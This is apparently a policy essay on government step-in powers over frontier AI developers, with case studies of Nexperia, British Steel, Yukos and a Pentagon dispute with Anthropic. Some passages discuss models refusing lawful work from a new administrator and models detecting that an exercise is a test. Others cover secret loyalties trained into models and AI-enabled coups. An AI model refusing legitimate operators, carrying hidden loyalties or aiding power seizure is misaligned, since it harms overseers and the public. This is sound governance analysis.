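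The staff's leverage may also shrink as AI does more of the research. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. jhallard expects a lab that depends on 15 executives and automated research to be easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, but nobody knows whether the last few dozen people will be replaceable.

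Automation could also make a step-in harder to staff. If officials restrict the most capable model because it is dangerous, the developer may lose the system that writes much of its code. The administrator would then need more human engineers while some were leaving.

### Nexperia's split

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of chips for cars and consumer electronics, belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economic affairs minister intervened under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), his order barred any change to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for a year. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) cites serious governance failures and says that regular production could continue.

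The next day, judges in Amsterdam held a closed hearing on how Nexperia was being run, according to Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on “historic” takeover at Nexperia* (2025). In October the court suspended the chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and placed the voting rights on Wingtech's shares under independent administration. An interim chief executive took over alongside a court-appointed director, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026).

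The state therefore controlled the headquarters, but Nexperia also relied on a factory in China. That same month, China blocked the factory's chip exports. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production. China lifted the block after Trump met Xi Jinping in late October. On November 19 the Dutch government (2025) suspended its order after constructive talks with the Chinese authorities.

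The order lasted 50 days, but the court's measures stayed in force afterwards and the company remained divided. The Chinese unit complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs it makes into finished chips, and headquarters said the unit ignored its instructions. According to Wingtech, as reported in Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, the Chinese operations rebuilt their computer systems after someone blocked employees' accounts in March 2026. A Chinese court also froze Nexperia's shares in several of its Chinese subsidiaries.

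*Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Nexperia was seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants. That month, a Dutch court imposed new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (Global Times, 2026).

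An American AI developer is less likely to split this way, because its owners and most of its important staff are usually in the United States. But it may keep copies of its weights in foreign data centers to serve customers there. An American order might not bind the data centers' operators, and their government could seize the weights or stop their removal. The developer should record every foreign copy beforehand and be able to disable it remotely, although disabling copies would cut off some customers.

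### British Steel's missing exit

British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe has the UK's last working blast furnaces. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, rejected £500 million in government support and announced plans to close them. Officials then learned that orders of raw materials were being canceled or diverted. If the furnaces ran out and cooled, restarting them would be difficult and expensive.

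Parliament met on Saturday, April 12, and that day passed a law letting the business secretary give British Steel instructions. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government’s intervention in British Steel’s Scunthorpe site* (2026) describes what followed. The government barred Jingye's representatives from the site and blocked their access to the company's accounts. Officials and Ernst & Young advisers arrived that evening, and British Steel appointed an interim chief executive two days later. The furnaces kept running, but on April 25 the plant was one day from reaching its minimum stock of iron ore pellets.

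British Steel's permanent workforce grew from 3,683 on the day of the takeover to 4,052 at the end of January 2026, although managers had started with 203 critical roles to fill. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Government’s intervention in British Steel* (2026), a record of oral evidence, union officials credit the takeover with settling the workforce. The plant also took on more than 50 apprentices, its first intake in years.

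Steelworkers had good reason to welcome state control, since they expected to lose their jobs without it. AI researchers would have other offers and might see the takeover itself as the threat. The plant's experience is therefore more useful for planning supplies and deciding who is in charge on the first day than for predicting whether staff would stay.

Even with a stable workforce, production was behind schedule almost every week, partly because the equipment was old. The government had spent £377 million by the end of January. About £359 million of that went to British Steel itself, or roughly £1.2 million a day. Jingye had reported losses of £700,000 a day, though the two figures don't measure the same thing.

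The National Audit Office found that the government had intervened without a clear exit strategy. A minister had promised to repeal the emergency law as soon as possible, but the state instead took ownership of British Steel on July 16, 2026, after 15 months of temporary control, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye* reports that an independent assessor would decide whether Jingye was due any compensation.

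Nobody had found a way to make the plant profitable, so returning it to Jingye would probably have brought back the threat of closure. Officials could more easily return a profitable AI developer to its owners if they knew which safeguards had to be in place first.

### Would the models accept a new manager?

An administrator may depend on a developer's models as well as its staff. Anthropic published a constitution in January 2026 that describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude should normally give Anthropic's official decision-making processes the final say on safety questions. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authorization, it should openly stop helping and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

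A lawful takeover could look a lot like theft to Claude. Suppose officials lock out Anthropic's managers, log in from unfamiliar accounts and ask Claude to help move the weights to a government server. Claude might refuse, as it should if the officials were thieves. Anthropic also tells Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims to speak for the company, and never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks.

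Claude's constitution does not rule out a lawful step-in. It bases Anthropic's authority over Claude on current laws and norms, which make the company responsible for training and overseeing the model. A new law could presumably transfer that responsibility to an administrator. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialized model might follow other rules.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models and then those from users. Under the spec, models should not adopt goals of their own, such as evading shutdown. An administrator who controlled OpenAI's rules could probably direct its models through the same chain, whether or not the takeover was lawful. This makes a takeover easier to carry out but gives less protection if the wrong people gain control.

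Both documents describe intended behavior, and real models sometimes behave differently. A step-in law would still have to settle who counts as the models' legitimate operator and how the developer should tell the models. The simplest method is to keep the existing accounts and approval procedures and put the administrator in charge of them. The law should also specify whether the administrator can retrain a model. jhallard imagines the government demanding a version of Claude that no longer refuses military tasks. An administrator appointed to secure the weights should not have the power to order such retraining.

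### A takeover plan

Most of the plan could go into the developer's living will.

| Item | What to settle beforehand | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Named administrator | A person and a deputy who know the company and have no stake in it or its competitors | A first day without anyone in charge |
| Retention pay | Who qualifies, the amount and the payment dates | Essential engineers leaving for competitors |
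| Cleared staff | Security clearances for enough employees and officials, with a way for foreign staff to keep working | Locking out the people who can fix a fault |
| Contracts | A temporary ban on canceling because of the step-in, as in bank resolution, and guaranteed payment | Loss of computing power or software |
| Custody of weights | A register of every copy, and two-party approval to move one | Theft, or officials keeping a copy |
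| Authority to halt training | Who can stop a run, and who can restart it | Delay while officials look for the right manager |
| Instructions to models | Who becomes their legitimate operator, and which rules stay fixed | Models refusing lawful work, or obeying unlawful orders |
| Rehearsal | A yearly exercise with the developer and its cloud provider | Finding missing passwords during a real emergency |
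| Step-out | Conditions for return, review dates and a final deadline | Temporary control that continues by default |

A large developer could afford retention pay. Paying 500 essential employees $1 million each to stay for six months would cost $500 million, less than three days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Retention pay would probably work better for operations engineers than for star researchers, because many researchers are already rich and care more about the company's mission. They may want written limits on what the government can do with their work.

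Stopping a training run should be easier than restarting one. In her plan for a government-run AGI project, Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that both technical staff and leaders be able to order an emergency pause. The project would also need to show that it was safe before each new stage. During a step-in, an engineer on the night shift could stop a run at once, but restarting it would require the administrator and an outside safety board to agree.

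Engineers also need a fast way to reach the people in charge. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence that began in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

A rehearsal should include a few surprises, such as an administrator who is on a plane or a cloud provider that doubts the order is genuine. The developer could also test how its models respond to new managers, although the models might detect that it is an exercise.

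### The first 72 hours

Suppose an outside evaluator confirms that a new model can break into well-defended systems. The developer cannot secure the weights, and officials authorize a step-in that covers only security, access and existing services.

In the first hour, before any public announcement, the cloud provider blocks transfers of the weights. The engineers save a checkpoint of the current training run and pause it. The administrator takes over the right to approve changes but leaves the operations and security teams logged in. Replacing every password at once could disable the monitoring that the administrator needs most.

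By Tuesday afternoon the chief executive and the administrator should speak to the staff together. If employees first hear of the takeover from a journalist, some will be talking to competitors by evening. They will want to know whether they still have jobs, what happens to their shares, and whether the government will use the model for something they object to. They should get written answers and their retention terms that day.

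Customers mainly need to know whether their service will change. The administrator contacts hospitals, power companies and other critical users first, and moves them to an older model if the new one is unsafe. An engineer tests the safety alerts to make sure they reach someone who can act on them.

On Wednesday the security team checks every known copy of the weights against the register and searches the logs for recent transfers. The administrator meets the heads of the research teams and asks which tasks only one person can do. Lawyers prepare for an early hearing where the developer can challenge the step-in.

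By Friday morning the administrator should report in writing on whether the weights are secure, who has left and which services have been disrupted. The report should list what the developer must fix before it gets control back, and set a date for the first review. If too few engineers remain to run the services safely, the administrator should close them in stages, starting with those that customers can most easily replace.

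## Could a trigger be used as a pretext for political seizure?

A president could use a safety finding to punish a company for its politics, or to take a technology he wants for himself. The finding would be a pretext, a stated legal ground that hides the real reason for an official act. Officials rarely admit to a pretext, so judges must infer it. They have more reason to suspect one if the stated ground fits the facts poorly, if the government does not act against rivals in the same position, or if the measure goes far beyond the stated risk. None of these signs is proof, because an official in a hurry may also justify a sincere concern badly.

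### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed.

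Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that lawmakers did not anticipate what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He offered to help the department switch to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger to the military and the second that it is essential.

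Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defense. The formal decision followed on March 3. On March 4, Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic and written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

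The government did have reasons. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He later said Anthropic had wanted the department to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. An Anthropic executive had reportedly questioned Claude's use in one operation, and a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, stresses the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

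These are good reasons to buy from someone else, but they don't explain why the Treasury had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor had to give it up for civilian work. The Justice Department took a narrower view of the ban in court, telling the judge that contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department of War, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

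### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law 2–1, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* includes parts of the majority's reasoning, as quoted in Anthropic's later petition.

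| Question | Judge Lin | Appeals court majority |
|---|---|---|
| What does the law cover? | Covert sabotage by an adversary | Controlling how a system works, whatever the motive |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It had no access to deployed models, and the military tested new ones | It could train its restrictions into the model |
| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
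| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond first | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |

All three signs of pretext appear in Lin's ruling. The law was about sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic.

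The comparison with rivals is less clear than the other two signs. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns, so they were not in quite the same position. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the appeals judges worried at a hearing in May that Claude was unpredictable. But every frontier model is unpredictable, so only the contract dispute can explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

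Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contract work.

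### How US courts treat pretext

The leading case is *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship, and said the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his tenure, and that his staff had looked for a department to request it. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that his explanation was contrived and sent the decision back to him. The administration ran out of time and dropped the question.

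The ruling is narrow. Judges normally consider only the agency's stated reasons and the record behind them, and they need strong evidence of bad faith to look further. An official may also have political motives as long as the stated reason is genuine. An agency that loses can try again with a better explanation.

Lin relied on this case. Michael finished his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government's explanation also changed during the lawsuit, from fear that Anthropic would shut Claude off mid-operation to fear that it would poison a future version. She treated the "very close" email as further evidence, since officials don't usually hurry to sign a contract with a company they suspect of sabotage.

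Courts are more reluctant to question motives in national security cases. Judges have less information than the military and no responsibility for defense, and a mistake could lead to deaths. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite Trump's earlier call to keep Muslims out. The policy needed only a plausible connection to security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court weighed the financial risk to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war when it refused to suspend Anthropic's designation in April 2026.

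A step-in would invite the same deference. Officials would probably cite classified tests of a hacking or weapons capability and argue that delay was dangerous. Anthropic had an unusually good case because Trump and Hegseth had announced their anger on social media, and a more discreet administration would leave much less evidence.

### Yukos, where the violations were partly real

A pretext can also rest on a genuine offense. Yukos was one of Russia's largest oil companies, and its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, funded opposition parties. After his arrest in October 2003, the tax authorities demanded more than $24 billion from the company. In December 2004 the state auctioned off its main production business to an unknown bidder, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that bidder within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft acquired most of what remained.

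In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay Yukos's majority shareholders about $50 billion. It found that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, not to collect taxes, but it cut the damages by a quarter because Yukos had abused tax breaks in some low-tax regions. Two tribunals in smaller cases had already found that Russia used its tax claims to expropriate the company, although Swedish courts later set those awards aside for lack of jurisdiction.

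The European Court of Human Rights agreed about much of what happened but was more cautious about motive. In 2011 it found that Russia had enforced the tax debts too quickly and harshly, but did not find that Russia had misused the proceedings to destroy Yukos. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge to the Hague awards in October 2025, but Russia had still not paid.

An AI trigger could be misused in the same way. If several developers have models above a capability threshold, a president could enforce the law only against the one that criticized him, and the official finding might still be entirely true.

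### Control of AI as a way to hold power

A government that seizes an oil company mainly gains money. By contrast, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that control of advanced AI could help a small group seize or keep power. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and civil servants, who can refuse orders or leak plans. If AI systems could do most of their work, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

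They identify three main dangers. A leader could deploy AI systems that are loyal to him rather than the law. Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that other people trust. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the best capabilities for hacking, strategy or weapons development. With these advantages, a group might carry out a military coup, or an elected president might gradually dismantle the checks on his power.

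A president who took over the leading developer could immediately gain exclusive access to its model, then order staff to retrain it. Seizing one developer would give much less of an advantage if several others had comparable models. The scenario also depends on AI being able to replace soldiers and officials, and nobody knows how soon that could happen. Davidson and colleagues consider the possibility of a coup serious enough to prepare for, but do not claim that one is likely.

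They worry about company executives as well as presidents. A chief executive who controls the best model could also secretly make it loyal to himself, and a step-in right might be the only lawful way to stop him. Ruling out state intervention therefore leaves the risk that an executive seizes power.

### Safeguards against a determined president

The table tests seven safeguards against the 2026 dispute and against a president who wants to get around them.

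| Safeguard | What it might have changed in 2026 | How a president could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent certification | Someone other than Anthropic's negotiating partner would have assessed the risk | Fire the certifier |
| Published findings | Anthropic could have answered the memo before the ban | Classify the important parts |
| Prior court order | A judge would have read the memo before agencies acted | Claim an emergency and ask for deference |
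| Equal application | Officials would have had to assess other companies' models too | Write a standard that only one company fails |
| Several signatures | Hegseth could not have announced the result alone | Fire anyone who refuses to sign |
| Expiry | The designation would have lapsed | Keep renewing it |
| Limits on using the model | Nothing, because the state never took the weights | Break them in secret |

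**Independent certification** guards against a pretext only to the extent that the certifier is free to refuse. Congress once protected many regulators from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has cut back that protection since 2020. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), it held that the president could dismiss at will the head of the agency that runs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In September 2025 it let Trump keep Rebecca Slaughter off the Federal Trade Commission while it considered whether Congress could protect such commissioners from dismissal.

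A step-in law should therefore assume that the president can fire any official who certifies a trigger. Such officials may be honest, but they are not independent of the president. Congress could have its audit agency, GAO, check the evidence and publish a report, although GAO could not order the takeover.

Published findings let outside experts check the government's reasoning, but some details of a dangerous capability have to stay secret. The law could require the government to publish a summary and give the full evidence to the developer's security-cleared lawyers.

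Existing law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not do so. The department's own rules also required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who ran research and engineering. Lin relied on both failures when she ruled against Hegseth. The appeals court, applying the other law, treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. On that reasoning, procedures give a company less protection when the official is more determined. A step-in law should therefore void any order that skips a required step.

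**Requiring a court order first**, as in the AEGIS draft, is probably the strongest safeguard, because the president cannot fire a federal judge. It works much better if the judge hears from both sides. In an emergency, the judge could approve only a short freeze until that hearing.

The FRONTIER Act would give a company less protection against retaliation than Anthropic had. Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic 27 days after Trump's post, but a company that accused officials of retaliation under the bill might have to wait out the 45-day provisional order.

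The best safeguard against a case like Yukos is to apply the trigger equally to all developers. The law could require officials who act against one developer to issue a written decision on every other developer above the same threshold, with reasons for any difference in treatment. An outside evaluator should run the same tests on all of them.

Requiring several officials to sign off on a trigger adds little protection if they all come from the president's cabinet. In 1973 the attorney general and his deputy resigned when President Nixon ordered them to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, but the next official in line carried out the order. The resignations still alerted the public and helped turn Congress against Nixon.

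**Expiry** works better if renewal requires consent from someone other than whoever ordered the step-in. Congress can't give itself a veto over step-ins, because the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). But it can write the statute so that every step-in ends after 60 days unless Congress passes a new law to extend it.

**Limits on using the model** matter most for the danger that Davidson and colleagues describe. They would let the state lock the model down without giving it a model of its own. The law could leave the weights in the developer's data center, forbid retraining except to fix safety problems, and require both the administrator and a court-appointed monitor to approve any new government use. The monitor would need access to the logs, since officials could otherwise break the rules unnoticed.

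### Legal cover or a legal limit?

Supporters of a defined trigger can reply that political pressure already happens without one. The government threatened and blacklisted Anthropic without any AI trigger, and in June the Commerce Department used export law to force Anthropic's models offline. A trigger with published conditions would give judges a standard to compare with the facts. If every lawful takeover also required a judge's signature, engineers and cloud companies that received an order without one could recognize it as unlawful and refuse to help.

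Opponents have reason to fear that a trigger would make a political seizure easier to defend in court. Hegseth lost in California partly because he had stretched a law about sabotage to cover a contract dispute. A law written for dangerous AI would fit a leading developer far better, so a president with the same motive might win. It would also authorize much more than a blacklisting. In Washington, the government won under a broadly worded law even without an AI trigger.

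A trigger reduces the opportunity for abuse only if it replaces the other powers a president could misuse. If Congress adds a step-in right and leaves procurement and export law as they are, the president simply has one more. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to use its emergency procedure, but even that rule would not have covered Hegseth's designation, because he never claimed that Claude might cause a catastrophe. Congress would also have to bar officials from using procurement law to punish a supplier in its non-government business.

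## Is pre-agreed escalation more credible than ad hoc seizure?

A government that publishes a trigger promises to act if a developer crosses the threshold, even if acting is expensive, and to leave a developer below it alone, even if the company is rich, useful or critical of the president. The promise to act should worry developers that are tempted to skip safeguards, and the promise of restraint should reassure investors and staff.

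The state's promise to step in under agreed conditions and its promise to hold off otherwise depend on each other. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot someone who takes another step works only if that person believes stopping will keep him safe. Likewise, a developer that expects a takeover whatever it does has little reason to pay for safeguards.

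### Why governments abandon good plans

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government says it won't build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the cost. So they move in, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

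In the general version, people make a decision in period one based partly on the policy they expect in period two. When period two arrives, the government treats that decision as fixed and chooses the best policy from there. The best plan made in advance would also account for how the expected policy affects people's decision, so the two policies differ whenever this effect exists and matters to society. This problem, called time inconsistency, doesn't require selfish or foolish officials. Stokey (2003) notes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households, where nobody's interests conflict.

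The flood plain example shows how the promise to act can fail. A developer that makes itself indispensable before officials act is like the people who build houses on the flood plain, because both make it harder for the government to do what it said it would.

The promise of restraint fails in the opposite way, because governments are tempted to intervene once the investment has been made. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone copy it, but few people would invest in inventions if governments always allowed this. Kydland and Prescott also suspected that companies in the 1970s were holding back from new oil projects because they expected price controls. Taxing away their "excessive" profits could not change past investment, but fear of such taxes would reduce future supplies.

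In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed making commitments credible by giving up the option of backing down, or by making it very damaging to back down. American troops in West Berlin could not have stopped a Soviet attack, but Washington could hardly have stayed out of a war after losing them. A government can also build a reputation for keeping its word, but takeovers of frontier developers would probably be too rare to establish one.

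### When would the state carry out its threat?

A simple rule is that the state acts if the harm averted exceeds the disruption caused, less the cost of being seen to back down:

harm averted > disruption − cost of backing down

The figures below are invented and could be in billions of dollars.

| Situation | Harm averted | Disruption | Cost of backing down | Does the state act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
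| No preparation | 60 | 80 | 0 | No |
| No preparation, but a public threat | 60 | 80 | 25 | Yes |
| A rehearsed plan | 60 | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| A rehearsed plan and a public threat, but a false alarm | 10 | 40 | 35 | Yes |

Without preparation, the threat is credible only if the state would lose more than 20 by backing down. If planning cuts the disruption to 40, the state has reason to act even if nobody would criticize it for backing down.

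A public threat is a worse way to gain credibility than a plan. In the second row, the state takes over mainly to avoid embarrassment, and the harm exceeds the benefit by 20. In the last row, officials carry out a takeover because they promised one, even though the harm exceeds the benefit by 30. A public threat may still be worthwhile if it frightens developers into behaving, since the state then never has to carry it out.

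Suppose safeguards cost a developer $3 billion and a step-in would cost its owners $15 billion. The developer will pay for the safeguards if it thinks skipping them would bring more than a 20 percent chance of a step-in.

If the state loses nothing by backing down, the plan changes its decision only when the harm averted is between 40 and 80. Below 40 the state would not act even with a plan, and above 80 it would act without one, much as Britain did at Scunthorpe. The US government also improvised its June 2026 order against Anthropic, but suspending a model is far less disruptive than running a company. An improvised suspension is therefore a believable threat, much more so than an improvised takeover of a working AI lab.

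Preparation also makes an improper takeover easier. Suppose a president would gain 50 from seizing a developer that had stayed below the capability threshold. Without a plan, he would lose 80 to disruption, which deters him. With a plan that cuts that loss to 40, he would have a net gain of 10, so deterring him would take a penalty of more than 10.

A well-designed plan would reduce disruption only for lawful takeovers. For example, the law could release the retention pay only after a certified finding and forbid cloud companies from handing over access without a judge's signature. A president who ignored the trigger would then face nearly all the disruption of an unplanned seizure.

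### Anthropic's pause pledge

AI companies have made similar promises about their own conduct. In December 2025, eight of the twelve company safety policies that METR compared set conditions for halting a model's development.

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It matched levels of capability with required safeguards. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fall behind.

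Version 3.0 dropped the pledge when it took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum about military use. An unnamed source said the timing was unrelated, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

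The political climate had also turned against regulation. Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would prompt governments and other companies to act, but this had mostly not happened. Finally, one company could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised a public list of safety goals, which are not "hard commitments", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

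In Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Shakeel Hashim accepted Anthropic's reasoning about competitors but objected to its claim that it "cannot" commit alone, writing that "will not" was more accurate. He concluded that voluntary commitments don't work and hoped for measures that companies can't discard so easily.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this would make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other. He still prefers Anthropic backing away from its promises openly to doing so quietly just before a release. He also quotes a clause from version 2 of the policy that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The pledge was therefore never unconditional, though he cites accounts of Anthropic employees describing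 it as firm.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, started out critical and became more positive. They already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also took seriously its concern that the old policy discouraged candor, because admitting a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a very expensive pause. But they worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without offering the same transparency.

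The decision rule helps explain why the pledge failed. Anthropic believed that if it paused alone, it would prevent little harm and lose its place at the frontier. The only reason to pause was the embarrassment of backing down, and the escape clause reduced that too. Anthropic did keep its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, which it had found manageable. This fits the rule but is weak evidence that the policy restrained Anthropic, since a company may keep manageable safeguards anyway.

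In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Outsiders must therefore predict what its managers will want at the time, as they must with any government that has no plan.

### Would a law have held better?

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. But each developer writes its own framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and explains why. A law of this kind holds a company to its current commitments without preventing it from weakening them later.

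A federal law requiring every American developer to pause under the same conditions would have answered much of Anthropic's argument about competition, because the company could not have changed the rule by itself and its domestic rivals would have had to stop too. But Chinese developers could have continued. The biological tests would also have been just as ambiguous, so a court would have had to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold when its own developer couldn't tell where that threshold was.

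Legislators also back down. In 1985 Congress passed the Gramm–Rudman–Hollings Act, which required automatic spending cuts if the government missed its yearly deficit targets. Congress loosened the targets in 1987, and in 1990, facing very large cuts, it replaced the system.

Presidents can decline to enforce a law. In 2024 Congress voted to ban TikTok from American app stores unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it by January 19, 2025. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline. President Trump took office on January 20, ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the ban, and extended the delay several times. About 170 million Americans used TikTok, so enforcement would have been unpopular. A takeover that interrupted a leading AI model could also be unpopular.

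Automatic cuts did take effect in March 2013, under a later budget law. Congress had designed them to be so unattractive that both parties would agree on an alternative, but they didn't. The cuts took effect because Congress did nothing, whereas the TikTok ban depended on an official choosing to enforce it. An AI law could also take effect by default if permission to use a dangerous model expired unless an official renewed it. A takeover can't happen by default, because somebody has to go in and run the company.

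### What could bind a government?

| Measure | Effect on the promise to act | Effect on the promise of restraint | How officials could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislation | Gives clear authority and makes backing down more embarrassing | Rules out takeovers below the line | Amend it or fail to enforce it |
| Money set aside | Cuts disruption by paying staff and suppliers at once | Helps if officials can't spend it without a finding | Spend it on something else |
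| Standing authority | Cuts disruption and improves estimates of harm | Small, since its staff may look for reasons to act | Cut its budget or replace its head |
| Rehearsals | Cut disruption | Weaken it, unless other rules limit takeovers | Stop holding them |
| Automatic measures | Remove the chance to back down | Help if the conditions are narrow | Change the threshold |
| Court-enforced limits | May delay action | Raise the cost of an improper takeover | Claim an emergency |

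No single measure secures both the promise to act and the promise of restraint. Legislation and courts do the most to secure restraint, while funding and rehearsals make it easier to act. Barring other agencies from suspending a model, as the AEGIS draft does, would also help secure restraint.

A standing authority can change whether the state acts, as well as how much disruption its action causes. The economist Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that a government could appoint a central banker who disliked inflation more than the public did. Similarly, the head of an AI authority who gave harm one and a half times its usual weight would treat a harm of 60 as 90 and act even without a plan.

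Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see when a government broke them, and suggested that changes to economic rules should take effect only after two years. That is too long for AI, where a capability threshold can be out of date within months. A 90-day delay would still stop an administration from raising the threshold for a friendly developer that was about to cross it, or lowering it to catch a critic. Kydland and Prescott would have allowed faster changes in emergencies, but many state takeovers of AI developers would happen in an emergency, so a law would have to define that exception narrowly.

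### England after 1688

The best-known historical account of a government binding itself is *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast. England's Stuart kings forced wealthy subjects to lend them money, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying his bankers, so lenders reasonably expected this to happen again.

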